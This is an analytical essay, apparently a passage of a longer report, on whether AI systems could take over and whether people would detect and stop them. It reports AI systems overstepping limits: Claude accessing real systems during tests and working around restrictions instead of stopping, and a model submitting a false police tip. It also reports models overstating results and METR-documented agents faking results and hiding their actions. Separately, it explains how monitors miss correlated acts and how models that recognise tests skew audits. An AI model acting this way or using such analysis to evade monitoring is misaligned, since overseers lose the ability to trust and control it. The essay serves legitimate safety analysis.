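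All of these plans begin with work an AI can do on a computer. To turn that work into hard power, the AI needs people who will act for it or machines it can direct. How many it needs depends on whether the aim is to win control or to manage without people afterwards.

Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and people now do most of the work that provides them. An AI that killed everyone next year would soon lose its own hardware. This is why robots matter in *AI 2027*, where, long before the killing starts, factories make a million of them a month. A takeover that leaves people alive doesn't need robots, because people work for whoever controls their wages or can credibly threaten them. Someone who thinks robots are decades away therefore has a strong argument against early extinction but a much weaker one against an early takeover.

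Current robots can do useful work under supervision. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That rate is fine when somebody can pick up a dropped part, but much less impressive for a factory with no people. If a job took fifty steps, each with an independent 96% chance of success, the robot would complete all fifty without an error only 13% of the time.

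General-purpose language models can drive robots too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. An agent that gained control of a robot might therefore not need a special model to operate it, but it would fail about four times in ten even in simulation, where no surface is unexpectedly slippery.

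The number of robots may be a bigger constraint than their skill. If a country has 10,000 capable robots and wants 10 million, it needs about ten doublings. That takes ten years if robots and factories double every year, or two and a half years if they double every three months. Better AI could shorten the doubling time by improving designs and running the factories, but people or machines would still have to mine the metal and pour the concrete.

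More computing power lets an AI run more copies of itself, or run them faster, which helps with every task that consists mainly of thinking. It also ties the AI to large data centers, which use a lot of electricity and have known owners.

### The dispute over an internet botnet

In September 2026, a public argument about one forecast depended on these points. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) considered a swarm more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face and similarly misaligned. He worried that such agents might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" within 6 to 12 months, and put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

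A botnet is a network of devices infected with malicious software that lets someone other than their owners control them. The operator can make them all send traffic to one website until it stops working, or use them to send spam and steal data. According to 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the forecast, American, German and Canadian authorities acted in March 2026 against four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. A decade earlier, the Mirai botnet infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and passed 600,000 at its peak. The internet connects billions of devices, so even the four botnets together made up well under 1% of them.

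Amodei's forecast, like Cotra's two weeks earlier, was about what AI would be able to do. He did not predict that a swarm would do it, and he gave a range of dates, from March to September 2027. Both details were easy to lose in retelling. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) opened with "within half a year", the short end of the range. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) put the damage at billions of dollars instead of hundreds of billions.

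Security specialists replied quickly, and Sabin (2026) collected several of their answers in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called taking over the whole internet nearly impossible and expensive, even for AI agents, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. This objection directly addresses the words "entire internet", and it works well for older malware, which carries a fixed set of attacks and stops when it meets a system they don't work on. It is weaker against agents that can study an unfamiliar system and work out a new attack, although each new attack would take time and computing power.

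Variety also gives little protection where many people use the same product. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. In 2024 a single faulty update from a cybersecurity firm had such an effect by accident, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, banks and government offices. Researchers have also used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack WeChat accounts and spread to each victim's contacts without anyone clicking anything.

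Dhamani and Madduluri can both be right. She denied that a swarm could control everything, and he said that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti similarly said a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous". Madduluri's and Nelson's points are reasons to take the damage seriously, but they don't support the claim that agents could take and keep control of the internet.

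Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Nobody quoted in the dispute answered her, and Amodei's essay gave few specifics. He could have said how many machines or which essential services the agents would control, or how long the machines' owners would be unable to remove them. A swarm that held ten million home routers for a month would meet some definitions but fall far short of others. Greg Notch of the security company Expel made a related complaint that such plots are easy to invent if nobody has to show the steps between the idea and reality.

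Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, raised the most interesting objection. He pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs its operator little to run, while a swarm of agents needs models and computing power. He called this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the agents use a commercial model, the company that sells it can watch them and cut them off. If they use a model whose weights anyone can download, somebody has to pay for the hardware.

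Cost limits how many agents a group can run. If running one agent cost a dollar an hour, to use an invented price, a swarm of 1,200 would cost about 860,000 dollars a month, which a criminal group might afford. A million agents would cost 720 million dollars a month, which it could not.

The need for hardware that can run AI is less of a constraint than it first appears, because the infected devices do not have to run any. The cameras infected by Mirai, for example, followed simple commands. A few thousand agents could look for weaknesses and write the malware while millions of hijacked devices carried out their commands. Cutting off the agents would leave an ordinary botnet that no longer adapted, and the authorities have some experience dismantling ordinary botnets.

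Lee's argument also assumes the agents have to buy their computing power. In Cotra's scenario, they are already inside an AI company and use its machines, so the company unknowingly pays for their computing power.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, made an objection about escape similar to Lee's. He told Ortutay that the best current models need massive data centres just to run, and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. He would find an internet takeover more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technological risks, thinks an AI could get round the problem by contacting a cloud provider and finding a way to run on outside hardware. It might pay the bills with its own money, or a customer who had not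 noticed it might pay them.

These two do address the same question, which is where a model could run once its owner wants it gone, and both can be right about the hardware. If only a few companies have suitable data centres, an escaped model would have to hide in one of them, and its ability to do so would depend on whether those companies know who their customers are.

Even a successful botnet would not be an AI takeover in the sense used here. Agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage without controlling any decision that matters to humanity. They would gain money, hiding places and the ability to threaten people by switching things off, but they would still have to turn those into that kind of control.

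### Whether ability turns into power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the last step is close to automatic. They made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that new AI methods, the products built with them, and the adoption of those products each move at their own speed. A hospital, for example, may take years to reorganise its work around a better model that a company can release in a day.

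They think we should measure power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, rules, budgets and contracts keep air traffic control on mid-twentieth-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks, and a more intelligent model would not change them.

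This argument is mainly about the economy, though people often cite it as a reason not to fear a takeover. On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that people can keep AI under control without aligning it, and that this does not seem particularly hard. They note that the two arguments overlap little and that someone could accept one and reject the other.

Slow adoption counts against the route to takeover that Christiano described in 2023, but much less against takeover by agents that gain access without permission. A hidden swarm of agents inside an AI company does not have to wait for a procurement process, and AI companies adopt their own products faster than anyone else.

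*AI as Normal Technology* also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions bear on takeover, because an AI without an army would have to rely on planning and persuasion. Scott Alexander, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason to expect that evolution on the African savanna made people as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed their point, which was that people keep extending their biological abilities with tools, and those tools now include AI. They also think forecasting is unlike chess, where a machine gains a decisive advantage by calculating faster.

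*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) takes up the chess comparison. For years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, teams of a person and a machine could still beat the best machine alone. Around 2013, the person stopped improving the team's play. The essay objects that if we always compare AI with "a human using AI", every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the human, so AI can never be judged the better of the two.

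The complaint is stronger for takeover than for the economy. In an office that uses AI well, a person and a machine work together, so it makes sense to measure their combined performance. In a takeover, AI works against people, so the relevant comparison is between that AI and people with whatever AI still works for them. This makes the question Karnofsky set aside relevant again.

The essay also disputes the split between intelligence and power. The most powerful people are rarely the cleverest, but they hire clever people, and an AI could likewise hire people and other AIs. Karnofsky had made a similar point, noting that people can rent servers and sign contracts online without turning up in person. The disagreement is partly about whether banks, landlords and cloud companies check who their customers are. If they do, an AI that can earn a fortune may struggle to spend it. If they don't,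 Narayanan and Kapoor's outside limits are weaker than they look.

A third criticism is that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and is weak evidence about the technology they are adopting. That is fair, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who say their slow timelines do not depend on capabilities ceasing to improve. They wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. Some of the argument is about the label "normal technology". A commenter on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* associated the term with smartphones and autocorrect, then noticed that Narayanan seemed to expect a gradual path to AI that could run a whole company by itself.

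Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, is the more serious difficulty for their view. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it, and they did not regard it as a crux, because it would leave the outside limits in place. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened.

By November 2026 they were giving it much more attention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended AI research. They still hold that how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast AI affects society. They also criticise the industry's chief executives and some of its fiercest opponents for assuming that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

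They doubt rapid self-improvement because of what they call a growing chasm between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. AI has produced original mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, but it is harder to check whether a research question was worth asking. In Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents wrote papers on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the expert reviewers rejected the results.

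### How much AI speeds up AI research

The faster AI research moves, the further the strongest systems can get ahead of everyone trying to keep up with them. Patel pointed out that outsiders may see a company's best model six months late. If progress doubles in speed, a six-month delay puts them as far behind as a one-year delay did before.

Amodei says this has begun. He wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He did not mean that people were no longer involved. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and such limits would be pointless if it had already happened.

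Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment.

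A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, shows how AI could write most of the code without making research much faster. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s and the rest goes at its old pace, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose coding takes 30% of researchers' time and AI makes it instantaneous. The other 70% still takes as long as before, so research goes only 1.4 times as fast. If AI does 80% of the work a hundred times faster, research goes about 5 times as fast, and at 95% it goes about 17 times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks. For Agent-4 to speed up research about fiftyfold, as it does in September 2027 of *AI 2027*, no more than 2% of the work could still go at human speed.

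The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice they would do more of whatever had become easier, for example by running many quick experiments instead of a single carefully planned one. The formula is most useful as a warning against converting "AI writes most of the code" directly into a rate of progress.

About six weeks after that report, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more like Amodei. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop the next Gemini models.

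The two accounts may be compatible. Progress in many fields gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, so AI could be helping a lot even if the pace only stays steady. The situation may also have changed over the autumn, or the company may have used a stricter standard in its report than its chief did in an interview. A public monthly index of the lab's progress would be better evidence than another interview.

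OpenAI has published something closer to that in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gives a record of its pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly the company's base models predict text they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

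This record is the best evidence that something has sped up, because it measures a quantity over several years. It does not show the cause, which may be better training methods found by AI or by people. Loss falling seven times faster also does not mean that useful abilities are arriving seven times faster, since nobody has a reliable way to convert one rate into the other. The record and the steady index also come from different companies.

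Testing AI on the research itself helps show whether it is causing such gains. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, separated the choice of experiments from the labour of running them. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. This measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

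Choosing experiments well matters because computing power is scarce and faster programming does not add to it. If waiting for experiments takes half of a project's time and AI makes that half 2.3 times as efficient, the project goes about 1.4 times as fast even if nothing else improves.

AI models did much worse on a harder task set by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but the method was not new to them.

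The results differ partly because the models were compared with different human work. *TasteVal* used a small group of experts working on assigned tasks. Epoch AI used a method that had already proved successful, out of everything researchers across the field had tried, and most human researchers would also fail to match it on demand. The tests also used different models, and results from older models become outdated quickly when a measure doubles every three months. Still, rapid self-improvement would need new methods as well as efficient experiments, and Epoch AI's test is the only one of these that required a new method.

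The evidence from 2026 therefore supports the view that AI is speeding up AI research, though unevenly. *TasteVal* and probably the change in OpenAI's loss are evidence that AI contributes to the research. People still appear to be necessary, because Google's engineers were still involved in 88% of code changes and the models in Epoch AI's test fell far short.

How much this matters depends on the route to takeover. A swarm of AI systems inside an AI company works at the speed of software, and faster research would add more capable systems to it every few weeks. A robot army can't form until factories have built the robots. If research accelerates and industry does not, the period in which AI systems are extremely capable but still need people to keep them running would begin sooner, and it could last for years.

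## Judging whether anyone would notice and act

While AI systems still need people to keep them running, people can stop a takeover by cutting the power. But first they have to know that there is something to stop. "We would notice and switch it off" is a common sceptical answer, and it combines several claims that could be true or false separately. To judge it, we can ask four questions:

1. Would a smaller incident come first and warn people?
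2. Would anyone notice a real attempt while it was under way?
3. Would they understand what they had noticed?
4. Would people act while they still could?

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. These roughly match the first three questions. The fourth is about companies and governments, and better tools for watching AI would not settle it.

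Suppose there is a 95% chance that someone notices a takeover attempt, an 80% chance that they then understand it, and a 70% chance that people act in time once it is understood. These invented numbers multiply to a 53% chance of stopping the attempt. A sceptic who says we would almost certainly notice and a pessimist who says our odds of stopping it are about even could both accept all three numbers.

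### Why a long plot is hard to hide

A takeover would probably involve a lot of activity. In Cotra's route, for example, rogue agents have to keep an unauthorised operation running inside a company for months. This activity leaves traces in logs, bills and network traffic, which engineers, security staff, cloud providers, customers or other AI systems could notice. The agents have to get away with every act, because being caught once would expose them.

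A plot that takes many acts can be hard to hide, even if people are unlikely to notice any one of them. If people have a chance q of noticing each act, and the acts are independent, a plot of n acts stays hidden with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 1%, a plot of 69 acts has about a 50% chance of being discovered. With 300 acts, the chance of staying hidden is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so people would discover about 95% of such plots.

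The answer is very sensitive to q, though.

| Chance of noticing each act | Share of 300-act plots that stay hidden |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

Nobody has measured this chance for the acts that a takeover would involve. Two people might both call it tiny, one meaning 0.1% and the other 2%, and reach opposite conclusions about whether a plot could stay hidden. The number of acts matters just as much. A plot of only 30 acts, each with a 1% chance of exposure, would stay hidden 74% of the time. More capable systems might need fewer acts or make fewer slips, so a reassuring calculation about today's agents may not apply to their successors.

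There could also be more than one plot. If 20 separate groups of agents each had a 5% chance of staying hidden, the chance that at least one stayed hidden would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But people would find 19 of the 20 on average, and after finding the first few they would presumably search much harder. The 64% is right only if they learn nothing from what they find, so the second question depends partly on the fourth.

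### When the acts share a blind spot

The calculation assumes that each act gives the watchers an independent chance to notice, which often won't be true. If all 300 acts take place in a part of the network that nobody logs, they are no more likely to be noticed than a single act there would be.

Suppose the average chance of noticing each act stays at 1% but differs between plots. In half of all plots, people have a 2% chance of noticing each act. In the other half, every act falls in a blind spot and the chance is zero. People discover almost all the plots in the first half and none in the second, so about 50% of plots stay hidden, compared with 5% if the chance were 1% in every plot. Someone who measured only the average chance per act could not tell these two cases apart.

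Something like this happened to Anthropic on a small scale in the summer of 2026. It searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed its model Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also turned out to have internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Reading the original 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have uncovered the fourth incident, because it was not among them.

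All four incidents had the same cause. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Nobody was looking for damage to real systems because everyone thought it was impossible.

Monitors can also miss the same harmful acts. If three monitors each miss 10% of harmful acts, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of them. If the three are copies of one model, they will tend to miss the same acts, and the figure could be close to 10%. Separate monitors that read the same logs have a similar weakness, since a gap in the logs affects them all. It helps to use checks that fail in different ways, such as another company's model, an occasional human review or a record of how much electricity the computers used.

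Having many watchers also matters less if most of them aren't looking. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), two of the affected organisations had not detected the activity themselves, even though they had the most reason to notice it.

Dependence between acts can also help the watchers. Someone who finds one suspicious act can use the records to find the rest, so a completely hidden plot may be fully exposed within a day. That is a good reason to keep complete records even if nobody has time to read most of them.

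### Too much activity, and less of it readable

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or just under 2%. Anthropic then had Claude read the flagged transcripts, which would have taken one person about 380 years of full-time work at five minutes each.

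The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring about incidents that resemble the known ones, but it is weaker evidence about anything the first scan was not designed to flag or Claude would not recognise as a problem. Also, the search examined old records. To stop a plot, people would need to find the few relevant records among millions while the agents were still working.

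At this scale, an AI company almost has to use AI to monitor AI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated monitor that watches tests as they run. When a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a monitor can raise q far above 1%, but only for the acts it recognises.

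Audits before deployment are also less informative when models can recognise tests. If a model would misbehave in 2% of real situations, but recognises nine in ten tests and behaves well in all of those, auditors will see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of their tests. They will underestimate the rate of misbehaviour tenfold, and running more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in that wrong estimate.

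Visible reasoning, the text a model writes while working out a problem, has partly made up for this. A file transfer looks much the same whether it is a backup or a theft, but someone who can read the agent's reasoning may learn its purpose before the transfer happens. This works only as long as models do their important thinking in text and the text reflects what they are doing.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports from UK AISI's tests of leading models that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. This is evidence against assuming that q will stay constant as models improve, though it does not give a value for q. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that developers should not gain capability at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise the result. A company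 that follows this advice may have to give up a faster or cheaper design, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on things Claude had done during tests and internal use that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

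- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- getting round the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. It judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the hacking incidents it had already disclosed. Most of the cases involved what it calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

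In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Late on the evening of 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip through a web form. In the tip, which ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes, the model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

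The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Their own system had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator.

The spam filter prevented the harm without anyone understanding what had happened. The police had the tip in their records, but they had no reason to think an AI had written it until Anthropic contacted them. If similar tips had gone to a hundred police forces, each might have discarded its own copy and none would have seen the pattern. People can therefore notice something without understanding it, even when it is simple to explain once someone has the facts.

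The delay is evidence about how low q can be for something small and unexpected, but it isn't evidence that a large plot could stay hidden. The tip was one act rather than 300, and at a 1% chance per act we should expect people to miss a single act nearly every time. A rogue deployment of thousands of agents would use a lot of computing power and be much more conspicuous than one form.

On the other hand, all of these delays happened without any attempt at concealment. Anthropic's review of the four hacking incidents found that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions or coordinate with other agents, yet the company took about seven months to find the January incident. A system that tried to hide its actions would presumably be harder to catch, unless the attempt itself raised suspicion.

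Understanding a serious incident takes longer than spotting it. OpenAI needed at least a week to realise its own models were behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks a proper investigation needs independent researchers to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for whatever encouraged it. They would also ask whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, though a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

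In Cotra's scenario, the company trains new models every few weeks. If it trained one every four weeks, it would train almost three in the 81 days between the false tip and the call to the police. The company might have stopped using a model by the time investigators had explained what it did.

### Whether a warning would come first

People would not need to act so quickly if they had a warning beforehand. Many who think takeover is unlikely expect warning shots, in which weaker or more reckless systems try something harmful and fail. They think this will alarm people, who will then fix the problem before a stronger system can succeed.

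How many failed attempts we should expect depends on how good a system's odds have to be before it tries. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and people change nothing between attempts, the average number of failures before the first success is (1 − p)/p. Systems that try at 10% odds would fail nine times on average, and systems that try at 50% odds would fail once. Systems that wait for 95% odds would fail about 0.05 times on average. In 19 cases out of 20, their first attempt would succeed, so no failed attempt would have warned people.

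The argument for warning shots therefore depends partly on motives. It works well if some systems are impatient, bad at judging their chances or about to be replaced by a model with different aims, but badly for a system that schemes patiently. A sceptic who expects plenty of warning should be able to explain why the first system to try would be an impatient one.

Incidents milder than an attempted takeover can also serve as warnings, and some have already happened. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by breaking out of test environments, faking results and trying to hide what they had done. So the prediction that AI systems would seem perfectly obedient until they took over was wrong.

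How much people learn from such incidents is more doubtful. Critics of the AI companies describe a recurring cycle. A company sees some misbehaviour in its models but invests too little in understanding it. Eventually the problem makes the model harder to sell or use, and the company can't wait for a real solution. It applies a fix that makes the misbehaviour rarer without removing the cause. The remaining misbehaviour is harder to detect, and the company goes on to build a more capable model. The measured rate of misbehaviour falls each time the cycle repeats, which looks like progress.

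A falling rate can also be real progress, since engineers in many fields make things safe by fixing one failure after another. The critics' point holds only if the fixes change the visible behaviour but not what produces it. METR's proposed investigations are meant to find out whether this is happening.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on the first system able to win

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a long series of lessons from earlier failures may not help once AI systems become able to defeat humanity. Until then, researchers can test a system, watch it fail and correct it. After that, they argue, a failure would kill everyone, so methods developed beforehand have to work the first time.

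In one example, you are thinking of making a co-worker called Bob dictator of your country. To be careful, you first make him pretend dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople could have beaten him up or removed him whenever they liked. Bob never had the option of sending the army to "oversee" an election, so you have learned little about whether he would do it.

Researchers might try to get around this by studying an AI's internal workings, or by staging a fake opportunity to take over and seeing what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both methods depend on a theory of how the AI's thinking would change if the opportunity were real. No laboratory can test that theory, and an AI that builds its own successors may change a lot in the process. They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try in an environment they could not reproduce, as with some space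 probes, but argue that those engineers understood what they were building far better than anyone understands AI.

One reply is that two situations can differ greatly and still be alike in the ways that matter. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. Because researchers cannot test a system under the final conditions, their methods might fail there. But to conclude that failure is likely, we need a reason to expect the difference between the test and final conditions to change how the system behaves.

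Another reply, from an alignment researcher, is that Bob would take on responsibility gradually rather than go straight from a pretend town to a real country. One generation of Bobs would do an intern's work, and later ones would manage teams, then perhaps run a real town, then a province. If they were all hiding bad intentions, they would have to hide them perfectly at every stage while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thinks it much more likely that people would see a series of increasingly large failures. They might still explain all the failures away, but they would have had many chances to act rather than only one.

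The counterargument is that each failure tests people's methods only at the level of capability AI has reached. Researchers will improve their training and monitoring after the last failure before a takeover becomes possible, but the improved methods get their first full test when a system is able to take over, and a single oversight is then enough for it to succeed.

The threshold formula from the discussion of motives helps show when each side is right. A system with a threshold of 60% keeps a clean record until its odds of success pass that point, then abruptly changes its behaviour, although its aims have stayed the same. Another system might dislike deceiving people so much that it would prefer cooperation even to a successful takeover, so its record would stay clean at any odds. We can't tell these two systems apart by counting takeover attempts from the period when neither could win.

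We might still tell them apart by their response to smaller temptations, such as a nearly certain chance to gain some extra computing power by deceiving someone. The system that dislikes deception would decline, and the other might accept. If bad motives usually show up in small things, the second reply is a good one, and the 2026 incidents are useful evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger case if the dangerous system wants only something that requires complete control, since it would have no interest in small prizes and good reason to decline them.

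Their argument also depends on how suddenly AI becomes capable of takeover. If the odds of success rise from 5% to 95% between one model and the next, there are no intermediate models to learn from. If they rise over ten years, systems that require different odds before attempting a takeover will reach those thresholds at different times, and some will probably try too early.

### Whether people would act in time

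The evidence on whether people would act is more encouraging when acting requires little sacrifice. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after one of them led a model to target real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), UK AISI restricted internet access, added monitoring during tests and reassessed how it designs them, and was ready to resume most of its testing by 1 October. Both organisations gave up something useful in response to incidents that had done little damage.

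These measures contain the kind of incident that prompted them. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) credits the companies with locking systems down quickly, but argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. A company can cut off internet access in an afternoon, but improving detection takes longer because researchers have yet to invent much of what it would need.

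Shutting an AI system down could become harder and do more harm the longer people wait. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* that Coxon was asked about a kill switch in September 2026. He thought one would probably work on many AI systems for now, but pointed out that there are a lot of switches, and that one might not work against a swarm that was hacking its way across the internet. Switching off a model during a test harms nobody, but switching it off later would badly harm a hospital or an army that had come to rely on it. In *AI 2027*, a committee votes to keep using Agent-4 after seeing the evidence against it.

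The most expensive response under discussion in 2026 was to slow the development of AI. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the whole industry to do this on 12 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that development should slow and hinted at a pact among the leading companies. The heads of rival companies rarely say in public that their industry is moving too fast, and these two did so about two months after the attack on Hugging Face. This is evidence against the view that every warning will be ignored.

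A company has little reason to slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it and the world would be no safer. An agreement would solve that problem, but competitors who agree to restrict what they produce run a serious risk of breaking competition law. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

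Even if the suit fails, it could discourage cooperation, because a company's lawyers may advise its leaders to stop discussing the subject with competitors. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might let companies share information about incidents, but a joint limit on how fast they develop AI would be much harder to allow this way.

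A government could avoid the difficulty by imposing the limit itself. On 29 September the heads of the leading AI companies met President Donald Trump at the White House and signed what he called a "constitution" for policing themselves. He described it as "morally binding", which leaves the companies to enforce it on themselves and one another. The agreement is better than nothing, and it came quickly for a government, but it does not remove the incentive to race, and a company that broke it would risk little beyond embarrassment.

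Other people thought the warnings deserved no response. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called the September discussion absurd and irresponsible, and wanted the public to treat leading AI researchers as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". He pointed out that in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI had considered the company's GPT-2 model, which is weak by current standards, too dangerous to release. He also objected to the warnings' assumption that people will be "completely powerless to intervene". Launching nuclear weapons, for instance, requires several people to cooperate, and large banks keep backups disconnected from any network.

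Sharp is right that anyone who predicts a takeover has to explain why such safeguards would fail. His point about GPT-2 also helps explain why people might ignore a real warning, since they discount those who have raised the alarm before. But these two points are in tension, because the ability to intervene is a good reason for calm only if somebody is prepared to use it, and people who have learned to ignore warnings will be slower to intervene.

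Delay matters because the chance to act may not last. In *AI 2027*, humans lose any plausible chance of control in about December 2027, some two months after the committee's vote. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He notes that AI models took only four years to go from barely producing usable code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

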